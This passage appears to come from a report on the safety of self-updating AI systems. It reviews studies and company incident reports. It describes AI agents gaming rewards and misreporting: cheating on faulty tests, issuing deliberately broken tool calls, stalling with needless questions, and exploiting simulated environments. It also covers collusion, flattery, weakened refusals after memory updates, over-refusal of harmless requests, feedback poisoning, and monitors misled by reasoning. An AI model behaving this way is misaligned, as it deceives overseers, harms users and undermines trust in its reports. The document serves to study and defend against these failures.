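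The number of reviewers needed depends almost entirely on traffic and the false-alert rate. If failures became ten times rarer, the company would need nearly as many reviewers to find one failure a day as it now needs to find ten. A monitor that caught every failure instead of 99% would find one more every ten days. Cutting the false-alert rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise precision to 9% and reduce the reading to about nine hours a day. A second monitor that rechecks the alerts could achieve this, but only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

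The 99% figure is hard to verify. Suppose the monitor caught only half of the failures. The five it missed each day would be among almost a million unflagged conversations, and a random sample of 10,000 of those would contain no failures 95% of the time. The company could plant known failures and count how many the monitor catches, but that would measure performance only on those kinds of failure.

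Record-keeping affects what the company can learn. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines safety monitors in self-driving cars. It finds that logs which record an error, but not whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger, can lead even a cautious assessor to dangerously optimistic conclusions. It also notes that a monitor's intervention can hide whether it was needed. If the car brakes and nothing happens, braking may not have been necessary. A support monitor that blocks replies creates the same difficulty, so the company should keep blocked replies for a reviewer to judge.

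### Clusters, attackers and unknown failures

The rule of three assumes that tests are independent, which is false when failures cluster. Suppose the 100,000 test conversations came from 500 invented customers with 200 conversations each. If a failure depends on who the customer is, repeating the test with the same customer adds almost no information, and n is closer to 500 than to 100,000. The bound is then 3/500, so up to 0.6% of customers could encounter the failure in nearly every conversation. If a million customers each have one conversation a day, there could be up to 6,000 failures a day instead of 30. Even this bound holds only if the invented customers are a fair sample of the real ones.

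*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who doubts that the tests are independent. In some cases, a longer run of tests without failures eventually lowers the confidence that the assessor can justify, because a very long clean run is also what one would expect from tests that keep repeating one another.

An attacker is worse than a cluster because an attacker looks for the failure. If a trick works once in 10,000 attempts, someone who makes 30,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. An attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it or publish it. The failure rate in last week's ordinary traffic is little help in estimating either risk. In a system that learns from feedback, an attacker may also be able to raise the failure rate.

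All these methods also need someone or something to recognise a failure. Computing power has made very large simulated tests affordable, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looking back on their earlier paper, warn that the doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment and the judge of the results are trustworthy. The rule of three can include this doubt. If the judge recognises a share d of the failures it sees, the chance of a recognised failure in any one test is d × p, and the bound becomes

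p ≈ 3 / (d × n)

If the judge recognises only half of the failures, the support assistant's bound doubles from 30 failures a day to 60. If the judge never recognises a particular kind of failure, d is zero for that kind, and clean tests can't bound how often it happens, however many are run.

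## Experiments on systems that update themselves

Between late 2024 and the end of 2026, several groups of researchers chose a failure in advance, let a system update itself in a laboratory, and checked whether the failure became more common. It did in most of their tests, though the size of the increase depended heavily on the tasks they picked.

### Weaker refusals after harmless work

Shao and colleagues tested all four kinds of updating, and their most striking result concerns memory. They let a coding agent work on 50 software problems over three rounds, during which it condensed its attempts into strategies and stored them. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model whose weights stayed fixed. The researchers then sent it 160 requests for malicious software such as ransomware. The model refused 99.4% of these requests without the stored strategies and 54.4% with them. The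 share of requests that ended in a successful attack rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with stored strategies, the agent neither refused nor succeeded. The agent also solved 60% of a set of software problems, up from 46%.

The stored strategies also made the agent's prompt much longer, and length alone might weaken a model's caution. Zhao and colleagues checked for this in separate experiments, in which agents stored experience from harmless web tasks and then faced harmful ones. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful tasks without memories, 51% with them, and 38% when the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. Four other models showed the same pattern on that test, so the increase came mostly from the content of the memories rather than the length of the prompt.

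Some of the apparent loss of caution was a gain in skill. Zhao and colleagues read the cases that had turned from safe to unsafe in a simulated household. In 18% to 39% of them, depending on the model, the memory had mainly helped the agent to format its output correctly. Those agents had previously failed for a technical reason, not necessarily because they were cautious. An operator would still have to deal with the harm, but the remedy is different because the agents may never have refused the tasks.

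Retraining the weights led to a slower decline in safety. Shao and colleagues trained small models, with 7 billion parameters, for 200 steps on programming exercises that the models invented and solved themselves, and tested them on harmful requests every ten steps. The share of safe answers fell gradually throughout. The exercises contained nothing harmful, so the researchers suspect that training to improve at the task weakened the earlier safety training. They call this evidence preliminary. In a related test, an agent that operates a computer no longer routinely refused harmful instructions after training itself, and began to click on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

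A steady decline like this is fairly easy to catch if someone keeps repeating the same test. Changes caused by memory can appear with less warning, as in the simulation where one high rating led to a series of refunds.

An automatic search tried 20 revisions of an agent's workflow for answering programming questions. In the best one, which looked harmless, the agent wrote three solutions and picked one. Accuracy rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, but the share of requests for malicious software that the agent refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Shao and colleagues traced part of this drop to the picking step, which tended to prefer the more detailed solution. When the request is for malware, the more detailed solution is usually the more harmful one.

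The 36.3% figure calls for some caution because the same model refused 46.3% of these requests at the start of another experiment by the group. The setup alone can apparently change the figure by ten percentage points, but the drop to 5.6% is too large for that to explain.

### Copying what scored well

An agent with a memory can also learn the wrong lesson from its successes. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases to test this, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case the agent saw six records of past interactions, three successes and three failures, followed by a new request. The records made a bad action look like the successful one. In one customer service case, refunds had earned high satisfaction scores and explanations low ones. When the customer asked about the exchange policy, the agent issued a refund.

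None of the seven models tested acted badly in any case without the records, but with them the models acted badly in about seven cases out of ten on average. The rate varied widely between models. In the run that human judges also checked, the judge model counted 14 bad decisions out of 40 for GPT-5 and 39 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4 made bad decisions in all ten customer service cases and in none of the finance cases. Shao and colleagues suggest that obvious danger, such as a plan to steal from a relative, is more likely to trigger a model's safety training than a needless refund.

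These records were written to mislead, and the instructions in the service cases defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. The test therefore measures how readily a model follows a bad record, not how often an agent would collect one by itself. The refund simulation is better evidence of how often that happens, because its agent built up its own memory, but it covers only one scenario with simulated customers.

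*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) describes two ways in which experience can override training. A single agent may break a rule, receive a reward and do it again. In a group, agents may also copy others they see rewarded for breaking a rule. In both cases, the weights stay fixed during the test, and the agent's behaviour shifts because its prompt includes a growing history of actions and rewards.

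To test the first mechanism, the researchers gave agents mathematics problems and a choice between calculating with a tool, which lost them 0.7 points, and reasoning unaided, which lost them 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 points on a hard one. The agents ran on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and on two versions of it trained further to use the tool when appropriate. One version was trained with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and the other with GRPO, which rewards good attempts. Each agent worked through up to five rounds of easy problems and then faced hard ones.

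The GRPO version used the tool on 57.3% of hard problems at the start and on 17.2% after five easy rounds. Its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%, below the 50.3% of the model without the extra training. GPT-4.1-mini's tool use fell less, from 58.6% to 47.1%.

Han and colleagues call this mechanism "self-interested", but the rewards suggest that the agents carried a habit from easy problems over to hard ones. Using the tool deducts half a point more than unaided reasoning, and a correct hard answer is worth five points, so the tool raises the expected score whenever it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points. If it helped as much as the falling accuracy implies, agents lowered their own scores by skipping it. A habit is arguably more worrying for an operator than self-interest, because fixing the rewards would not necessarily remove it.

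### Unsafe tools and saved procedures

Shao and colleagues tested tool reuse by giving agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and invited the agent to write a reusable tool, such as one that unpacks an archive of files. In the second, the agent reused the tool where security mattered, such as on an archive that might be built to overwrite system files. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 56% to 76% of cases, averaging 65.5%. In some cases the tool was faulty, and in others it was sound but the agent skipped a necessary check. The results show that insecure tools are common, but not that reusing tools increases the risk, because there are no comparable figures for agents that wrote new code for the second task.

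The agents were even less careful with other people's code. The researchers made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, then asked agents to turn each one into a tool. The most careful of the six models refused 7.28% of the samples, and GPT-4o refused only one.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) supplies the missing comparison for a related kind of update, the saved skill, which is a written procedure that an agent keeps for later tasks. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends local configuration files, which often contain passwords, to an outside address, and to save this as the standard method. Much later, in a new session, someone asks for the standard setup. The agent finds the skill and follows it, sending the files out, although this second request is innocent and the agent would have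 handled it safely without the skill.

Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method. Each run had 21 tasks, and the researchers erased everything between tasks except the agent's saved skills. Nine tasks were malicious, nine were related but harmless, and the last three, also harmless, took place in a new session. Another agent did the same tasks without saving anything. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 went on to cause harm in the new session. The other six stopped at some point between saving an unsafe skill and acting on it, which suggests that there is more than one place to put a check.

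Half of the tasks these agents learned from were malicious, far more than an ordinary office assistant is likely to encounter. All the agents also ran on the same underlying model, and the researchers built the tasks from patterns of failure they had already reproduced. For these reasons, the experiment is poor evidence of how often harm would spread through saved skills, though it is good evidence that it can.

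### A twin that never updates

Comparing an agent before and after it updates itself leaves some doubt about what caused a change in its behavior. The later test might be harder, the prompt might differ, or the agent might have an unlucky run. To rule out the first two explanations, Das and colleagues give every updating agent in SEABench a twin that uses the same language model, starts with the same files and receives the same tasks, but may not rewrite its instructions, memory or tools. If only the updating agent leaks a medical record, neither the model nor the task can explain the difference. Chance still can, so the comparison needs many pairs.

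The agents work as personal assistants for a fictional person whose emails, bills, appointments and messages are stored in 89 linked files. They first do ordinary tasks, with feedback that pushes them to be quicker, more complete or more consistent. Updating is then switched off for a set of tests in which the same habits could cause harm, though each test has a safe solution. For example, an assistant that has learned to combine every relevant record before a doctor's appointment may do the same when an employer asks a question.

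In the main results, the updating agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and their twins failed none. An automated search had rewritten the tests to find cases where the updating agent failed and its twin stayed safe, which partly explains why the twins had no failures.

A fairer count includes every version of the tests that the search tried. By that count, the updating agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and their twins failed 833 (24%). Only the updating agent failed in 514 cases, and only the twin failed in 242. Those 242 must reflect either chance or cases where updating made the agent safer. The gap between 514 and 242 is far too large to be chance, but it probably still exaggerates the effect in ordinary use, because the search targeted failures in the updating agent and not in its twin.

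Updating tools was the most dangerous, with failures in 56% of the main tests, compared with 39% for updating instructions and 37% for updating memory. One agent changed a tool that removed private details by default so that it removed them only on request. The updating agents also completed more of the tasks, 47.2% compared with 35.7%, so an operator who tracked only task completion would see an improvement.

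The comparison with the twin shows that updating as a whole made the difference. To trace the difference to one update, an investigator would need a twin that lacks only that update. Das and colleagues leave this to future work. A company that keeps old versions of its agents' memory and tools could probably build such a twin after an incident.

### Training on users' approval

Experiments by Williams and colleagues in 2024 found that harm can concentrate in a small group of users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B, a small open model that had already had safety training. They had it talk with simulated users who gave a thumbs up or down, retrained it on the rated conversations, and repeated the cycle. When all the users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to give them.

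The researchers then made only 2% of the users susceptible, in a setting where people brought personal problems to a chatbot therapist. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and they gave high ratings when it encouraged a harmful wish, such as taking drugs. The other 98% rewarded sound advice. A chatbot that treats everyone alike loses the approval of one group, so the highest total score goes to one that tells the groups apart. Training produced such a chatbot even when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility, because other differences between the users served as cues.

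Two safeguards gave disappointing results. In the first, the researchers mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have been falsely reassured. In the second, another language model removed harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk customers out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter removed the failures it could recognise but missed most cases of this new one, so training favoured it.

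Williams and colleagues used language models instead of real people to play the users. They concede that one of their four settings, in which users enjoyed the results of bad advice, was unrealistic. They found the same problem when they repeated the main experiment with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but all the models they tested are small and old by the standards of late 2026. However, their argument requires only a few users to behave like the simulated ones, by rewarding harmful answers and giving the model some clue that they will.

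Later work studied malicious users rather than susceptible ones. Hillel and colleagues simulated an attack in which an ordinary user's votes plant false claims in the model for all users. The same attack could also spread invented financial news or make the model write less secure code. A few hundred interactions were enough, and scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer checking an update for lost ability would probably approve it.

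These tests used models with 7 billion parameters and simulated feedback. In one set, the planted examples made up a tenth of the training data, a much larger share than one person could normally contribute to a big company's data. Hillel and colleagues cite other research suggesting that the number of planted examples matters more than their share. If that holds for training on feedback, a large company's size protects it less than the company might expect.

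### Learning from other agents

Agents can also learn bad behavior from one another. Han and colleagues tested their second mechanism, imitation, with groups of eight agents that each decided whether to join a collusion scheme. Members' capital grew by 20% if enough agents joined and shrank by 20% if too few did, while agents that stayed out kept what they had. Every agent saw the results after each round.

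When the scheme needed four members, agents without special training colluded 76.8% of the time. Training against collusion cut this to 57.1% with DPO and 35.7% with GRPO. Collusion then rose again over three rounds if the scheme needed only two or four members. In one group trained with GRPO, five agents joined in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. If the scheme needed six or eight members, early attempts failed and collusion fell, often almost to zero. The process therefore weakened the effect of the training when collusion succeeded but reinforced it when collusion failed. These results come from seven hand-written scenarios and a model with 8 billion parameters.

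In a third test, agents negotiated over a number that some had to push up and the others had to push down. An agent broke its role if it moved the number the wrong way or left it unchanged, so an ordinary compromise could count as a violation. Violations increased over six rounds for GPT-4.1-mini and the untrained Qwen model, but stayed low for the model trained with DPO. Han and colleagues conclude that current training methods offer limited protection against tipping, though their negotiation results are a partial exception.

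Vaid ran the largest of these experiments, with 20,111 agents and newer models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get around the tests and told agents to report any problem they couldn't solve. Agents learned from each other by reading a shared record of their teammates' work, without being retrained.

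When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents in new teams with an empty record had no example to copy, but 33% still cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests.

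Cheating spread even after a reviewer rejected it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked much better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record had no label on the cheat, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted. A review that catches a violation after other agents have read it may therefore come too late unless someone also removes the violation from the record, which Vaid did not test.

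How long the habit lasts is less clear. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, against 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The difference was much smaller, 39% against 32%, when a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rule. This is moderately good news for self-updating systems, since notes are what such a system would keep. Mao and colleagues found more carryover, perhaps because a saved skill gives the next agent exact instructions.

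Most of Vaid's agents ran on one OpenAI model, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so it would be premature to rank companies based on these results.

### How far the fixes worked

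The simplest fix is to add a sentence to the prompt. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as reference material and make its own decisions. Refusals of malicious requests rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, with no loss of coding ability. In the 40 cases with misleading records, a similar instruction cut bad decisions from 71.8% to 51.4%. A safety reminder at the selection step of the altered workflow raised refusals from 5.6% to 13.1%. In all three tests, the added sentence recovered roughly a quarter of what updating had lost.

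A warning about unsafe projects worked better with downloaded code, raising the most careful model's refusal rate from 7.28% to 69.0%. But a prompt that made an agent suspicious of every project would also raise that rate, and an agent that rejects good tools is not much use. Zhao and colleagues saw this problem when their agents stored examples of refusing harmful requests in memory. The agents became safer but also began to refuse harmless requests.

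Repairing the weights was harder. Shao and colleagues gave one of the self-trained models a short course of extra safety training on 1,000 pairs of example answers. Its share of safe answers rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its level before self-training.

Mao and colleagues had more success by checking each skill twice, when the agent saves it and when the agent retrieves it for a later task. The first check can delete or narrow the unsafe part of a skill but can't add anything. Harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks because some deletions removed steps they needed. A second version, which replays harmless tasks before it accepts a deletion, kept almost all the usefulness and cut harm by 16 percentage points. The researchers tested the method on one kind of agent and on their own benchmark, so it may do worse against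 failures it was not built for.

An operator can monitor the agent's reasoning instead of checking its updates. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning and blocks answers that seem likely to cause harm. It caught 56 of 79 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures that came from altered instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that came from tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the tool. False alarms are a bigger obstacle. At the same rate, the monitor would raise about 97,000 false alarms a day for the support assistant with a million daily conversations. Reasoning can also mislead a monitor. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

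Checks on whole updates can also block improvements. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), a study of agents that revise their own stored instructions, safeguards halved the share of harmful updates that got through, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the share of improvements missed rose from zero to 16.5%. With or without the safeguards, the checks agreed with the agents' later results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time. The safeguards evidently let fewer updates through overall without making the checks better at telling good updates from bad.

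### Comparing the studies

The best-supported finding is that harmless experience can make an agent less careful. Shao and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Das and colleagues all found this effect using different agents and tests, and the Zhao and Das studies had controls that rule out the obvious alternative explanations. The size of the effect is much less certain. It ranges from an eight-point gap between the SEABench twins to a 45-point fall in refusals for one coding agent, though the 45-point figure comes from a weaker comparison.

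The results on retraining are the most dated. Williams and colleagues and Hillel and colleagues used models with between 7 and 27 billion parameters, as did Shao and colleagues in most of their self-training runs. This is partly because outside researchers can't retrain the leading commercial models on their users' feedback. The studies of memory, tools and imitation include much stronger models, which often did better, but not reliably. Failure rates in SEABench's main tests ranged from 30% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 61% for Kimi K2.5. Which model is used may matter as much as whether it is allowed to update.

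*Beyond Endpoint Performance* found that failures to retain earlier abilities were concentrated in a few update paths, so average performance could rise while some agents became much worse. The same could happen at a company with thousands of separately updating assistants.

None of these studies measures how often such failures occur in real deployments. Their users were simulated or absent, and the researchers built or chose the tasks to bring out failures. A test made up entirely of malicious requests gives the chance that a system fails when it receives one, but an operator also needs to know how often such requests arrive, which can only come from records of systems in use. Suppose users ask the support assistant for malware in one of every 100,000 conversations, or ten times a day, and its refusal rate falls as the coding agent's did. The assistant would go from failing to refuse one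 such request about every 17 days to four or five a day. If these requests were 100 times rarer, it would fail to refuse one about every three weeks, even after the fall.

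## Case reports from systems in use

Composer, Cursor's coding model, learns from real programmers instead of the simulated users in most laboratory experiments. In March 2026 Cursor described this training and two faults the training had caused. OpenAI and Anthropic have also explained how faults in ChatGPT and Claude reached the public in 2025, although neither company was continuously retraining its model at the time.

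### How Cursor retrains Composer

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent that can read files, run commands and change code at a user's request. Composer is the company's own model for that agent. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and has since renamed the product, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). This account describes the training cycle as it stood in March.

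The company first used the method on Tab, a smaller model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward rule. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the user will accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected score for showing it is

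0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by staying silent unless the chance of acceptance is above one in four. Collecting the data for each training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss.

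Composer's cycle, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, has three steps:

1. People work with the current checkpoint. The editor records how they respond, and Cursor converts billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from these sessions into reward signals.
2. Training adjusts all the weights so that well-scored behaviour becomes more likely.
3. If automatic tests show no significant regressions, the new checkpoint goes to users who let Cursor choose their model, and the cycle starts again.

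At five hours a round, Cursor can release up to 33 new checkpoints a week. Rounds are short because feedback is most useful for training the version it was collected on, and training on older data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. A slow human review would therefore either delay training or mean that it continues with feedback on an older version.

Cursor checked the benefit with an A/B test, which compares results between groups of users given different versions. With the retrained Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not give the number of users, the length of the test or the margin of error. The differences may well be real, given how much traffic Cursor has, but two of the three measures record whether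 users seem content, and an edit that contains a security hole also stays in the code until someone notices the hole.

The automatic tests mostly measure how well the model does its job. The main one, CursorBench, consists of tasks from the company's own engineers. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median task requires changes to 181 lines of code and has a description of only 390 characters. Other tests cover ambiguous requests, following instructions, code quality, interruptions, and whether the model leaves code alone when the user has only asked a question. None of the tests named in the report specifically covers security or harmful requests, though Cursor may run others before each release.

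In July 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* disclosed that an earlier copy of the company's codebase had accidentally entered the model's training data and given it an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor could not say how large the advantage was. Grok 4.5 is a different model from Composer, but the same accident could weaken the test for any model that the company trains on its own data.

Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, described another weakness of testing in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He said the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and then tries tricks that earn a better reward in the simulation. This is a good argument for training on real use. It is also a reason to doubt a clean test result, because Cursor runs CursorBench on the same infrastructure as its simulated training.

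### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer began to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward.

Suppose, for illustration, that a completed task scores 1 and a failed one scores −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a proper attempt scores −0.6 on average, so training makes proper attempts less likely there. A broken call has no score, so training never discourages it, and it becomes more likely as proper attempts become less likely. Jackson and colleagues describe the calls as deliberate, but this explanation does not require any intention on the model's part. They fixed the fault by counting broken calls as negative examples, but do not say how they found it.

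The other fault was harder to see. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it could not lose points for code it had not written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, but under this rule asking more of them never lowered the model's score. Jackson and colleagues write that the rate of editing would have dropped precipitously if they had not intervened. They caught the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stop it, but they do not give the new rule.

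Both faults came from an option that let the model avoid a penalty. Tab has such an option by design, because showing nothing scores zero and is often the right choice. But when someone asks an agent to do a job, doing nothing is usually a failure.

The tests before release might not catch a growing habit of asking questions. A hesitant model could do well on the test for unwanted edits. The editing rate might also decline too gradually to count as a significant regression. If it fell by 1% with each checkpoint, it would be down by more than a quarter after a week of five-hour cycles.

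### Do users expose the cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on real use creates more opportunities for reward hacking, but argue it also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their software to work, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" that the company can use to improve training.

Later experience at Cursor supports the point about simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes artificial training tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one case the model recovered part of the deleted code by decoding a leftover cache file. No user was there to object, and Cursor used AI-based monitoring tools to find the problem.

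The two faults in production are weaker evidence that users expose cheating. Cursor's own monitoring revealed the clarifying questions. A programmer who gets one needless question can't know that the model is asking such questions more often than it did last week, because seeing the trend requires figures for many users. Users may have reported the broken tool calls, but Cursor has not said so.

Both faults also annoyed the programmer. The claim is much less convincing for harms that the programmer does not notice. Suppose Composer writes a login page that works but lets an attacker read other people's accounts. The programmer keeps the code and doesn't complain, so the training data records a success. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, but the hole might not be discovered for months, and it might harm the programmer's customers instead of the programmer. Hillel and colleagues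 showed in the laboratory that training on votes can make a model write less secure code, and Cursor's account does not rule out the same thing happening by accident.

Jackson and colleagues say that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. It is doubtful whether it does, and users may want things that are bad for them or for others. In Cursor's favour, programmers are unusually good at catching faults because their code has to run, many have automatic tests, and colleagues often review their work. People who ask a chatbot for medical or personal advice have no comparable checks.

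Cursor's account leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge its human oversight. Jackson and colleagues do not disclose whether a person approves each checkpoint or whether anyone regularly reads a sample of conversations. They also do not say what size of regression blocks a release, how many checkpoints have failed the tests, or how the company would return to an earlier version. People clearly investigated the two faults and designed the fixes, but most checkpoints may reach users without anyone looking at them, or an engineer may sign off on every one.

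### The sycophantic version of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Approving feedback from users had contributed to the problem. The release was a discrete update, one of a series that OpenAI had been making to the model's personality and helpfulness. Staff assembled the new version, tested it and decided to release it, so they had several chances to stop it.

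OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several adjustments meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Each adjustment had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably added to the problem, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI found that a user's stored memory can increase sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so in general.

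OpenAI's tests before release gave little warning of the sycophancy. Results on its fixed sets of test questions generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although some of the company's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.

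Some of the expert testers who talked with the model at length said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good test results. It released the update because users had responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. It monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday it saw that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

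This episode weakens the case for relying on real users to expose bad behaviour, since their ratings helped cause the fault and their reaction in the A/B test helped get the update released. But user feedback after release was also among the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw the update within days. The responses may have differed because a thumbs-up rates a single reply, and a flattering reply can be pleasant to read, while someone who has used the model for a weekend can object to the flattery as a pattern. An operator that only adds up ratings will miss that objection.

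OpenAI's procedure also depended on having a stable version to watch and an obvious one to restore. On Cursor's schedule, about 14 new checkpoints could have appeared between the Thursday and the Sunday. Staff would have had to work out when the flattery began before choosing which checkpoint to restore.

OpenAI promised that behavioural problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results were good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes offer a new version to volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That might help only against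 flattery that people eventually tire of.

### Anthropic's serving faults

In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models received worse answers, although the company had not retrained the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the problem to the servers and software that process requests and produce replies.

A routing error on August 5 sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4, about 0.8% at first, to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The harm was uneven because once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their later requests were likely to go there too.

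Two more faults followed in late August. A wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious errors into code. Separately, Anthropic had rewritten the code that picks each next word and removed a workaround it thought was no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug that sometimes caused the system to discard the most likely word, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed this bug in one model, Haiku 3.5, and suspected it in two others.

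Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and corrected the routing on September 4, 30 days after the error began. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), reported on September 12 that the company had identified the root causes.

At a rate of 0.8%, a random sample of 375 requests has a 95% chance of including at least one that went to the wrong server, so sampling alone does not explain the delay. The difficulty was recognising the damage. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a degraded reply could still pass a test, and Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It also did not run its quality tests continuously on the live service, where the routing error occurred. Privacy rules limited engineers'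 access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce. Because three faults overlapped, with different symptoms on different platforms, the complaints did not point to any one cause.

Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive tests and planning to run them continuously on the live service. It also promised tools for investigating user reports while preserving privacy, and asked people to keep sending reports.

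An operator of a self-updating system would find the same faults harder to diagnose, because the model itself keeps changing. If answers got worse for a fraction of users, the operator would probably first suspect something the system had learned, and could waste weeks examining updates when the cause was a misconfigured server. At one checkpoint every five hours, the system could have produced 144 checkpoints between the start of the routing error and its correction. Training could also prolong the problem, because users would have given bad ratings to replies that the servers had spoiled, and the next update would have adjusted the weights as if they were at fault. To avoid this, the operator needs a record of which server and which model version produced each reply, and a way to exclude the affected replies from training.

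### What a company's own account can establish

Only Cursor could have explained how discarded examples led to broken tool calls, because the explanation depends on private details of its reward rule. Such admissions are fairly credible, since a company has little reason to invent a fault in its own product. The reports from Cursor and OpenAI are also evidence that versions of the problem Williams and colleagues found in the laboratory with simulated users occur with real ones.

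The accounts are less reliable about causes. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal to see whether the sycophancy went away. Outsiders can't run that experiment, and they can't tell from a list of promised changes whether the company made them.

How much a company discloses can depend on the reaction it gets. The programmer Simon Willison criticised OpenAI's first post as "relatively thin", then welcomed the much fuller second one (Willison, 2025). The testers' doubts appear only in the second post, though they are arguably the most useful fact in the episode for anyone designing a review process.

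None of these accounts gives a failure rate for self-updating systems. Anthropic's figures are precise, but they describe server faults. Cursor does not say how many reward hacks it has found or how many users encountered them. The main faults were in weights or servers, so the cases also provide little evidence about stored memory.

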